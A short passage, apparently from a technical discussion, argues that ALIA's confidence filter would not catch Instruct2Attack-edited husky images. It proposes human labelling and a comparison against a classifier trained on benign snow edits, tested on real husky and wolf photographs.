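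ALIA's confidence filter wouldn't solve this for attacked pictures. It would remove pictures that the classifier confidently got wrong, whether or not the husky was intact. Instruct2Attack stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer, so many of its pictures would probably fall below the filter's confidence threshold and be kept. People would have to label at least a sample. The classifier would then need to be compared with one trained on the same number of benign snow edits, using real photographs of huskies and wolves with and without snow.
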